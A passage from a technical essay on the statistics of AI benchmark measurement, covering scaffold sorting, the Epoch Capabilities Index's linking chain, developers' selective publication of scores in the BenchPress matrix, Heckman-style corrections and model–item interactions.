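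Sorting would change the estimates in the example with one shared scaffold. Suppose developers with strong AI models also write better scaffolds, so that ability and the quality of a developer's own scaffold have a covariance of 0.1 (a correlation of about 0.26). The variance of scores in developers' own scaffolds rises from 1.0 to 1.2, because the covariance counts twice, while the variance in the shared scaffold stays at 0.7. The covariance between an AI model's scores in the two scaffolds rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An analyst who assumes no sorting then gets the following estimates.

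| Component | True variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Scaffolds | 0.3 | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |

The estimated ceiling on reliability with one scaffold is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, but the true ceiling is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The design meets the criterion for identification and the estimates fit the data perfectly, so no check of fit would reveal the error. HAL's pairings are more complicated, and the estimate there could be too high or too low.

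An analyst could check for sorting by comparing the estimated abilities of the AI models that ran in each scaffold, or could give groups of AI models their own means, as in the two-group example. Comparing two scaffolds using only the AI models that ran in both would avoid the assumption but discard most of the USACO data. Hardy and colleagues concede that random effects do not correct for selective evaluation or reporting.

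Hardy's team defend their approach by arguing that the reliability figures need only a few variance components, not an accurate effect for every scaffold, and that wide intervals correctly indicate too little overlap. This is a fair answer to the complaint that most cells are empty, but not to the objections about related AI models and sorting, because the intervals are calculated assuming independence and can't show when that assumption fails. The team also stress that their figures describe the current competitors. If the leading AI models perform similarly, σ²(m) is small and reliability is low, however good the benchmark.

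### A nearly complete design with five AI models

Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) avoided sparse overlap by running nearly every combination of AI model, scaffold and question. Six AI models answered largely the same 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusing harmless requests. Each AI model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, the second added a critic, and the third, called "map-reduce", split each question into parts for separate calls to the model. After exclusions, 60,112 results remained.

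Even with so few gaps, the reliability of an AI model's average safety score, treating both benchmarks and scaffolds as random, was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The overlap is not to blame. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid results for sycophancy, and the variance between AI models therefore comes from only five of them. The estimate also changes a lot with small changes to the data:

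| Data | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five AI models | 0.25 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0 to 0.87 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0 to 0.75 |
| All six AI models, with a method that allows gaps | 0.37 | 0 to 0.89 |

Gringras projects that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability to 0.51. That projection uses the same five AI models, so it is no more certain than the original estimate. HAL has ten times as many AI models but far less overlap.

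Scaffolds had a small average effect, accounting for 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks. These shares are not comparable with HAL's because they are on the scale of raw passes and come from a model with no term for individual questions. Despite the small average effect, there were large interactions. With the map-reduce scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 on the same questions.

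Part of that interaction may come from the scaffold changing the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The calls that worked on the parts treated them as open-ended, and only the final call received the options again. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching matched questions from multiple-choice to open-ended, which also required different scoring, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on three of the safety benchmarks.

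As with Messing's prompts, this effect belongs in the error only if map-reduce is a scaffold that people might reasonably use, rather than a faulty way of giving the test. Gringras includes the effect because map-reduce is a common pattern in business software, and recommends reporting a separate result for every combination of AI model, scaffold and benchmark instead of one composite score.

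## The Epoch Capabilities Index: linking benchmarks across years

HAL could run nine AI models on all its benchmarks because those models and benchmarks were in use at about the same time. This becomes impossible over several years. *Interpreting ECI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years. After that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best AI models score close to the maximum, and evaluators move on to harder tests. An AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still places both on one scale by using AI models from the years between that were tested on both older and newer benchmarks.

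### One scale from 1,324 scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They use each AI model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published results for single questions. For AI model m and benchmark b, the expected score satisfies

log[score / (1 − score)] = α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope like the one GIM has for each item. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

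Ho and colleagues dropped AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, or 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

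The slopes make linking harder than in an additive decomposition, where one path through the incidence graph is enough. Suppose a single AI model, with capability C₀, joins the older results to the newer ones. Multiplying the distance from C₀ of every newer AI model and benchmark by any number k, and dividing the newer slopes by k, leaves every expected score the same. The data therefore cannot show whether the newest AI model is half a unit or five units above C₀. A second linking model with a different capability determines k, because the older benchmarks fix the distance between the two linking models.

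### A penalty that works as shrinkage

Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes this out for M AI models and B benchmarks:

sum of (predicted − observed score)² + w × (sum of C² + sum of D² + sum of α²)

where w = 0.1/(M + 2B − 2). Epoch AI calls the penalty a small term "to improve fitting efficiency", but it is equivalent to a random-effects assumption. Suppose the errors are normal with variance σ²(e), and capabilities come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(c). The most probable capabilities then minimise

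sum of squared errors + [σ²(e)/σ²(c)] × sum of C²

so w corresponds to σ²(e)/σ²(c). With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, w is about 0.0004. The mean squared error of the fit is 0.0098, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 units for capabilities. Since GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only about one unit apart, the penalty hardly moves an AI model that has several informative scores.

The penalty can matter more for a whole generation of models and benchmarks. If the newer half of the data, about 90 AI models and 19 benchmarks, were linked to the older half only by one score of 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, the newer half would keep 85% of its distance from zero, because the penalty adds up over 109 capabilities and difficulties. If the linking score were 95%, it would keep only 17%. The real data have many more links, so the pull toward zero should be much weaker, but it works in the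 same direction as the shrinkage that halved the gap in the two-group example.

Ho and colleagues did not vary the strength of the penalty in their robustness checks, but one check tests its influence indirectly. They replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimates changed very little. Without a penalty, a new anchor would only change the scale, and the estimates would be identical after conversion to common units. The small changes therefore suggest that the penalty had little influence on most estimates, though this check would not detect an effect of the penalty that is the same under every anchor.

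Epoch AI has since switched the index to a Bayesian fit, described in its *Methodology*. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, described the change in a report of 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's page *Alexander Barry*. Capability and difficulty now have flat priors from −50 to 50, so nothing pulls them toward a common value and they behave like fixed effects. A group of AI models with no links to the rest would now get a very wide interval, whereas the old penalty would have placed it near zero. The fit still shrinks the slopes and each benchmark's noise, which are random effects with estimated spreads. Epoch AI still uses the penalty in its separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

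Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 AI models. The fit includes an AI model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and known benchmark errors. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to them.

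### Why a connected chain can still be weak

In such a network, the precision of an estimate depends on both the number of scores behind it and how well the network is connected. A benchmark may have scores from 20 AI models that are poorly linked to anything older. Jochmans and Weidner prove a bound on the variance that includes both the local links and how well the whole network is connected.

For the AI model or benchmark numbered i, let d(i) be its number of scores. Let h(i) be the harmonic mean of the number of scores that its direct neighbours have. (The neighbours of a benchmark are the AI models that took it.) The strength of the whole network comes from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which has one row and one column for every AI model and every benchmark. Its entries are 1 on the diagonal, −1/√[d(i)d(j)] where i and j have a score together, and 0 elsewhere. The smallest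 eigenvalue of this matrix is always zero. The second-smallest, λ₂, is zero if the graph is disconnected and close to zero if removing a small share of the links would cut it in two. If errors are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², then

variance of estimate i ≤ [σ²/d(i)] × [1 + 1/(λ₂h(i))] − 2σ²/m

where m is the total number of scores. The estimate is relative to an average over the network, weighted by the number of scores.

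Suppose a chain has ten generations of benchmarks, with four in each, and nine cohorts of 20 AI models. Each cohort takes the benchmarks of two neighbouring generations, which gives 180 AI models, 40 benchmarks and 1,440 scores, close to the size of the dataset that Ho and colleagues used. For simplicity, assume all the slopes are equal and known, so the decomposition is additive. For this chain, λ₂ is 0.015. A benchmark in the newest generation has 20 scores, from AI models with eight scores each. Counting only those 20 scores would give a variance of σ²/20, or 0.05σ². The bound is 0.46σ², and the exact variance is 0.11σ², more than twice the variance calculated from the benchmark's own scores.

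Testing more AI models in each cohort raises d(i) but leaves λ₂ at 0.015, because the chain stays the same length. Extending the chain to twenty generations lowers λ₂ to 0.003. Adding one benchmark that is run on all 180 AI models would raise λ₂ to 0.07 and require only 180 more scores.

Jochmans and Weidner found a λ₂ of only 0.0039 for their network of North Carolina teachers, where the usual standard errors were much too small. Their network of occupations, which joined two occupations whenever British workers had moved between them, had a λ₂ of 0.33, and the usual formula understated the variance by only about 3%. They joined teachers directly to teachers, so these values are not strictly comparable with those for the chain. They also point out that more years of data do not automatically help. More years of benchmark results may add AI models at the new end of the chain without strengthening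 the middle.

Anthropic ran into this problem with a private version of the index, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation. The private version covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The links between the public and private data are sparse, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

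### Errors that add up along the chain

The bound also assumes that the errors average zero. Suppose nine overlaps join ten generations, and each overlap measures the gap between two neighbouring generations with a typical error of 0.1 units. If the errors are independent, the typical error from end to end is 0.1 × √9, or 0.3 units. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to 0.9 units. At 0.55 units a year, these errors equal about six months and 20 months of progress, respectively.

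Errors in the same direction could easily arise. When a benchmark is new, few AI models have been trained on its questions. A year later, the questions are on the internet and developers have had time to tune for the benchmark. The AI models that link it to the next benchmark then score higher on the older one than their capability warrants. This makes the next benchmark look too hard and makes every AI model that takes only that benchmark and later ones look too capable. The same thing can happen at each later overlap.

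The length of the unit can drift too. If each of the nine overlaps made the newer units 5% longer than the older ones, the newest unit would be 1.05⁹, or 1.55, times as long as the oldest. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that even without drift, modelling assumptions determine the index's intervals. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling in place of the S-shaped curve. It fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), although the two shapes imply different distances between AI models near the floor and the ceiling.

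How much this matters depends on the comparison. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to measure how far the AI models tested in academic papers were behind the best ones available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points. That figure depends mainly on short stretches of the chain, because the two models in each comparison were often fairly close in time. But the paper also found that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year, which requires a point to mean the same thing in the earlier and later years.

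### How links disappear

A score near 0% or 100% gives little information about capability. The expected score p changes with capability at a rate of α × p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. In a least-squares fit, the information from one score is proportional to the square of that rate. The current index uses a Bayesian method that assumes scores vary less near the limits, so it gives extreme scores more weight. The table compares the two methods, assuming a typical noise of 0.1 for the Bayesian one.

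| Expected score | Information relative to a score of 50%, least squares | Same, present Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (or 20%) | 41% | 67% |
| 95% (or 5%) | 3.6% | 27% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 0.2% | 17% |

Under least squares, 28 scores of 95% count as much as one score of 50%. The Bayesian fit makes better use of extreme scores if its noise assumption is right, but it is more sensitive to answer-key errors, which have a large effect on scores near 100%.

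The slope therefore limits how many years one benchmark can link. In Epoch AI's current fit, an AI model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, ARC-AGI is informative about leading models for roughly eleven months and WeirdML for two and a half years. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that covering a wider range makes the result noisier, because spreading a fixed number of questions over more difficulties leaves fewer at each level.

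Old benchmarks also stop getting new scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, splits capability into four skills and adds human test-takers. One skill is answering older question sets such as OpenBookQA. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores from AI models released after mid-2024, and most of the last models tested already scored about 90%. Recent AI models' positions on that skill come from a prior that assumes each release in a family tends to improve on the one before.

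The Policy Lab's researchers needed such priors because only 6% of the cells in their table had scores. Without the priors, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills. Adding a ranking of the human groups still left two incompatible solutions, and only the assumption about model families made the runs agree on one set. The four skills therefore depend partly on assumptions about which human groups and models should perform better than others.

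The researchers propose running current AI models on the old benchmarks. This would replace an assumption with data, but if the new models score 99%, each result will do little to link the old benchmarks to newer ones. Running AI models of middling capability on neighbouring generations of benchmarks would add more information for the same number of runs.

### Benchmarks that nobody passes yet

At the hard end of the scale, the data often cannot separate a benchmark's difficulty from its slope. Suppose AI models with a capability of about 2.5 score 2% on a new benchmark. The log-odds of that score are −3.9, so the difficulty must be 2.5 + 3.9/α, where α is the slope. The difficulty is then 3.3 if the slope is 5 and 4.4 if the slope is 2, a difference of about two years of progress.

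Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them are on the flat part of the curve. The penalty may add to the overestimate. In this example, with WinoGrande's difficulty set to zero, the penalty is smallest at a slope of about 2.5 and a difficulty of about 4.1. A benchmark whose true slope is 5 would then look 0.8 units too hard until some AI model did well on it. Epoch AI refits all the data together, so that new result can also shift the scores of AI models whose own data have not changed.

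Errors in a benchmark can also look like difficulty. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, turned out to have errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so no AI model could score above 57% on the old version. Epoch AI now rescales scores on that version so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, and a model that got 40% is treated as having 70%. Without this correction, the benchmark would have seemed to contain many very hard problems.

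Epoch AI treats the corrected version of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark. When an AI model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected one. This prevents similar questions from counting twice, but it removes every direct link between the versions, so they can be linked only through other benchmarks.

### Changing scaffolds and withdrawn AI models

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. In the 2025 dataset, its own evaluations used consistent settings and covered many of the same AI models, which made them useful for linking benchmarks. The scores for another 32 benchmarks come from independent leaderboards. Those for the other 14, including nearly all the oldest, come from developers' reports, and developers choose which scores to report.

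Ho and colleagues say that outside evaluators generally did not run every AI model on a benchmark in the same scaffold. They left out scaffolds built specially for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the decomposition has no scaffold term. If evaluators give each new generation of models better tools, the index counts the improvement in tools as capability, and the excess accumulates along the chain. HAL could estimate some scaffold effects because it ran several AI models in more than one scaffold, but in the index's data the scaffold often changes with the year.

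Rerunning the old models in a current scaffold would help, but many are no longer available. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3 that Ho and colleagues included in a longer analysis, so outside researchers cannot run it on a newer benchmark or repeat an old one. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody can add scores that would link it to other models.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can still run it on a benchmark it was not tested on. The 2025 dataset includes several such models from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. But Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks. This could make the models unusual as linking models and weaken a chain repaired only with them.

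Scarce links make progress in the earliest years hard to estimate. Only a handful of AI models from 2019 to 2022 had usable results, so the main analysis starts in 2023. Adding about 100 scores from the earlier years lowers the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may really have been slower then, but Ho and colleagues warn that the estimates for early AI models are especially unreliable.

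### Which checks test the links

Most of the published checks don't test the links between old and new benchmarks. Predicted scores match actual ones well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But a good fit within each benchmark doesn't test the estimated distance between old and new ones, as in the two-group example with no shared items.

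The misfits matter for the links because they show that AI models have lasting strengths in particular fields. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. The same pattern appears in Epoch AI's separate scores from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. If coding benchmarks provide most of the links in one period, the scale for that period depends on which company's models took them. The index treats errors on different benchmarks as independent, so its intervals leave out this source of error.

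The error bars in the 2025 paper have a similar gap. Ho and colleagues changed one capability or difficulty estimate at a time and recorded how far it could move before the fit became 5% worse. This method cannot show whether the estimates for a whole generation could shift together with little effect on the fit.

They also varied the minimum number of benchmarks an AI model needed for inclusion. The estimates stayed similar, with more outliers when the minimum was lower. Raising the minimum removes the AI models with the fewest scores and keeps those that link the benchmarks, so this check does not test how the estimates depend on overlap.

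Removing benchmarks at random is a better test, because it cuts real links. Over 100 random selections, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But an error that all the links share would be present in every selection.

Ho and colleagues also checked for tuning by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with capabilities estimated from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but chance could explain a difference of that size. The comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it provides little evidence about the older links.

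The most useful outside evidence comes from task time horizons. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. This measure compares old and new models by human working time, so it doesn't depend on the chain of benchmarks. Index scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

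The index and time horizons both rise with time, so a high correlation between them is not surprising. A steady drift along the chain of linked benchmarks would go unnoticed because it would change only the slope of the line relating the two measures, but a sudden change in the length of the unit would bend that line. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Evaluators stopped running many of the older question sets around that time, so a faulty link between old and new benchmarks could have produced the same pattern. Time horizons show a similar acceleration in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four, which makes a faulty link a less likely explanation.

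Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the index. The time horizons can now help link models from different years, but they are no longer an independent check on the result.

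## The BenchPress matrix: scores that developers choose to publish

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and chooses which benchmarks to include. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses these reports for some of its benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) rely on them more heavily in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They built BenchPress, a method that predicts an AI model's missing scores from its published ones, and fitted it to public scores they gathered.

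The search for scores began with the announcements, system cards, technical reports and model cards of a few prominent AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These documents usually give scores for competitors as well, so each new name led to more documents. When no new names turned up, scores from six public leaderboards filled gaps. By May 2026 the BenchPress matrix covered 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and keeping only AI models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight left 84 AI models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. A larger version from August 2026 has more than three times as many cells before filtering but less than twice as many scores, so only 4.3% of its cells are filled.

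Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures for how many of the scores come from developers. They write that roughly half come from outside the AI model's own developer, but in a chart caption they attribute about four in five to the developer's own materials. Both could be right if the larger figure includes scores that one company published for another company's AI model, but they don't explain the difference. By either figure, developers chose a large part of what the matrix contains. Developers' announcements also take priority when sources disagree. In the paper's sample record, GPT-5.2 has a score of 100 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, from OpenAI's announcement, and the 99 in a model card is stored as an unused alternative.

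### Why a cell is filled

The harm that gaps do depends on what caused them.

| What decides whether a cell is filled | Example | Fixed effects | Random effects with one common mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A rate limit cuts off some runs | No bias | No bias on average |
| Sorting by ability and difficulty | New AI models take new, harder benchmarks | No bias if the design is connected | Bias, unless each group has its own mean |
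| Selective publication | A developer publishes a score because it turned out well | Bias | Bias |

Only selective publication violates exogenous mobility, because whether a cell is filled then depends on luck or on the AI model's fit with the benchmark. Fit is how much better the model did on that benchmark than expected from its general level and the benchmark's difficulty.

If this fit is normally distributed across benchmarks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer publishes only the results that beat expectations, the published scores are 4 points too high on average. This is because the upper half of a normal distribution has an average of √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations above the mean. If the difficulties are known, increasing the number of published scores from 20 to 200 reduces the standard error of the AI model's estimated level from 0.67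 points to 0.21, but the estimate is still centred 4 points above the truth. Shrinkage removes little of this bias, since it weakens as scores accumulate.

The excess depends on how selective the developer is.

| Share of results published, best first | Excess in the published average |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 points |
| 80% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points |
| 20% | 7.0 points |

The excess biases comparisons between AI models when one developer publishes only the best half of its scores and an independent leaderboard runs a competing model on every benchmark. If every developer published the same share, the excess would cancel in these comparisons, and the benchmarks would only look easier than they are. The bias can be worse in tables that include competitors. If a company publishes only the benchmarks on which its model beats an equally able rival, its own scores will be 2.8 points too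 high on average and the rival's 2.8 points too low.

These figures illustrate the mechanism, but nobody knows how selective developers are. Ho and colleagues found little difference in estimated capability between the benchmarks that leading developers report and the ones they don't. But their comparison used the same division of benchmarks throughout, so it could easily miss a developer who picks different benchmarks for each new AI model.

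In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) hid every wrong answer on a random selection of items to simulate gaps that depend on the results. They report that their fitting method still ranked the AI models accurately. This is weak reassurance about published scores, because they hid all the AI models' wrong answers on the same items, whereas a developer can hide its own AI model's poor results and leave everyone else's in place.

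### Correcting for selective publication

Economists have a standard correction for this problem, which James Heckman published in 1979. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried it on benchmark results. It uses one equation for publication and another for performance:

a score is published if q + u > 0

score = expected score + e

Here q measures how likely publication is for reasons the analyst can see, and u stands for all the other reasons. The error e has standard deviation σ, and its correlation with u is ρ. If u and e are normally distributed, and u has a standard deviation of 1, the average published score is

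expected score + ρσλ(q), where λ(q) = φ(q)/Φ(q)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at q and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the probability of publication. λ is close to zero when publication is almost certain and grows as it becomes less likely. For the developer who publishes the better half, ρ is 1, σ is 5 and q is 0. Since λ(0) is 0.80, the formula gives the same 4 points.

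The analyst can estimate q from the pattern of filled cells, but also needs ρσ. If q depends only on the AI model and the benchmark, then so does λ(q). AI models could then have high published scores because they are able or because their developers are selective, and only the exact curve of λ would distinguish the two. That curve is derived by assuming normal distributions, so the correction would depend on the shape of a distribution that nobody has observed in full.

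A better correction needs a variable that affects publication but not performance, which economists call an instrument. Suppose equally able AI models appear in long reports, which publish the best 90% of results, and in short reports, which publish the best 20%, and that report length is unrelated to performance. The published averages are 6 points higher in the short reports, where λ is 1.40, than in the long ones, where λ is 0.20. So ρσ is 6/(1.40 − 0.20), or 5, and the correction subtracts 7 points from the averages in short reports and 1 point from those in long reports. If developers had chosen which results to publish regardless of score, the two averages would have been equal and the correction would have been zero.

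In Howe's simulations, the correction's performance depended heavily on the instrument. The error had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the unseen reasons for selection. Where selection was unlikely, ordinary predictions had an average bias of 0.44. The correction reduced this to 0.002 with an instrument, but two versions without one left biases of 0.58 and 0.78. The simulated instrument affected selection as much as all the unseen reasons combined, and most real instruments are probably weaker.

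Howe also tried giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were rarely selected. The bias rose to 0.68, even when the weights came from the true selection probabilities. Weighting restores the right mix of cases, but the selected cases within each kind are still the ones with favourable errors.

The benchmark results came from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most results and used a method's scores on the other datasets to measure its ability, without an instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of plus or minus 1, which would mean that the errors in the scores completely determined the unseen reasons for publishing. The other estimates differed in sign. One was 0.87 for ImageNet-ReaL, an image-recognition dataset, as if authors published their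 better results. Another was −0.90 for machine translation, as if they published their worse ones. Howe presents these results as a warning, not as estimates of the bias.

Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as instruments. Page limits might work for academic papers, but a company's announcement on its own website has none. A developer can't report a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, and this has nothing to do with performance. But release dates need to be used with care, because an AI model may do unusually well on an older benchmark if the questions were in its training data, and then the release date affects performance too.

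### Choosing items by ability on purpose

In *Fluid Benchmarking*, a method from Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, strong AI models get hard items and weak ones get easy items by design. The method starts from the difficulty and slope of every item, estimated from 102 AI models on a public leaderboard. It then tests a new AI model one item at a time. If s is an item's slope and p is the probability of a correct answer at the current estimate of ability, the item's information is

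s²p(1 − p)

The evaluator gives the AI model the most informative unused item, updates the ability estimate, and repeats until the budget runs out. On MMLU, scores from this method predicted results on a related benchmark better than those from a random sample with fifty times as many items, and they fluctuated less from one stage of training to the next.

This is an extreme form of sorting. The AI model tends to get items it has about an even chance of passing, so its raw pass rate says little about its ability. Yet the sorting doesn't bias the ability estimate. If θ is ability, the probability of the whole record is

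P(item 1) × P(answer 1 given θ) × P(item 2 given answer 1) × P(answer 2 given θ) × …

The evaluator chooses each item using only the answers already recorded, so the terms for the choice of items don't contain the ability θ. These terms multiply the likelihood by the same number for every possible ability, so they don't affect which ability fits best. Eggen and Verhelst could ignore the assignment of items in multistage tests for the same reason. Statisticians call the unrecorded answers "missing at random", although the choice of items may involve no chance.

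The argument requires the evaluator to keep all the answers, and selective publication breaks this condition. The chance that a developer publishes a score depends on the score itself, and the scores that developers withhold are missing from the record.

The estimate also assumes that one number describes an AI model's ability on every item in the benchmark. Hofmann's team fitted each benchmark separately, after finding that a single ability for all six worked less well.

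### What one ability per AI model leaves out

If an additive decomposition were exactly right, subtracting each benchmark's average would leave the same list of AI-model effects in every column of the matrix, and one factor would explain all the remaining variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked this on blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. In a block of seven benchmarks and 11 AI models, one factor explained 78% of the variation and two explained 91%. In three other blocks, one factor explained 86% to 91% and two explained 95% to 98%.

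A few factors can fit these blocks well simply because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six AI models had scores on all of them. Once the averages are removed, the scores of six AI models can vary along at most five factors, so two factors would explain a large share of the variance even in random numbers.

Prediction provides stronger evidence. BenchPress puts percentage scores on the logit scale, gives every benchmark the same mean and spread, and fits

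score = AI model's average + benchmark's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + error

where the AI model's values u₁ and u₂ multiply the benchmark's values v₁ and v₂. A penalty shrinks these interaction terms, but not the averages. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 15.6% of the true score using benchmark averages alone. Adding the AI model's average reduced it to 11.8%, and adding the two interaction terms reduced it to 7.8%. So an additive decomposition does miss something systematic.

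Using more than two factors made predictions worse, but this may only be because 2,604 scores are too few to estimate a third. AI models could differ in many more ways than can be detected from a sparse matrix.

The first factor is close to general capability, and every benchmark has the same sign on it. The second has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. It is unclear how much of this contrast is a real difference in skills. The coding end includes older sets such as MBPP+, and the other end includes two mathematics contests from 2026. Few AI models are likely to have scores on both, so the factor may partly reflect which cells of the matrix are filled.

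Sorting also distorts the AI model's average in BenchPress. The method standardises each benchmark using the AI models that took it, so a typical leading AI model gets zero on a benchmark that only leading ones took, and a typical older AI model gets zero on an older benchmark. Without shared items, the two groups in the worked example would both average zero, despite the gap of 2 units between them. The interaction terms may recover part of such a gap. The problem matters less for prediction, because the method adds the benchmark's average back at the end.

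Adding factors can make some selective publication harmless. If a developer publishes coding results because its AI model is good at coding in general, a decomposition with a coding factor can treat that choice as sorting. But the analyst needs the AI model's results on other kinds of benchmark to estimate the factor, because coding scores alone could equally come from high general ability.

Interactions also exist within a single benchmark. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 AI models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They place AI models and items as points on a map and fit

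log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the item − distance on the map

An AI model does better, relative to its general level, on items that are closer to it on the map. For a task called Web of Lies, items whose correct answer is "Yes" are in one area of the map and those whose correct answer is "No" are in another. One AI model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while another did the reverse, so their pass rates are 49% and 51%. An additive decomposition would give them almost equal ability estimates and would not show that each seems to give the same answer every time.

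In another comparison, a small Phi-3 model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had totals only 14 correct answers apart, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. That count alone doesn't prove an interaction, because two AI models that each have an independent 60% chance of passing an item would disagree on it 48% of the time. Luo and colleagues have better evidence from predicting hidden answers for 100 AI models. Their baseline already let each AI model's performance vary with the task and the correct answer. Adding the map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, and it helped in all ten tests.

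Rankings can depend on whether these interactions count towards the score. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated advantage from each AI model's preference for particular answers, the Phi-3 model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median change was 61 places. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. In a smaller experiment with 17 AI models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the text of the answers, instead of their letters, from 0.98 to 0.88.

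All the AI models in the BBH data were tested on the same items, so interactions matter only for deciding what the score should include. When a matrix has gaps, interactions also make an AI model's estimated ability depend on which benchmarks it was tested on.

### What hidden scores can test

BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models scored at least five points apart on a benchmark, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which benchmarks are worth running.

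Some of the lower error figures in the paper understate BenchPress's prediction error, because they count the scores it was given as predictions with zero error. In a test on 27 AI models, using only data from before each one's release, the median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. An AI model needed at least 21 scores to be included. For one with exactly 21, ten of them known, ten errors would automatically be zero, and the median would be the smallest of the 11 errors on scores BenchPress had to predict.

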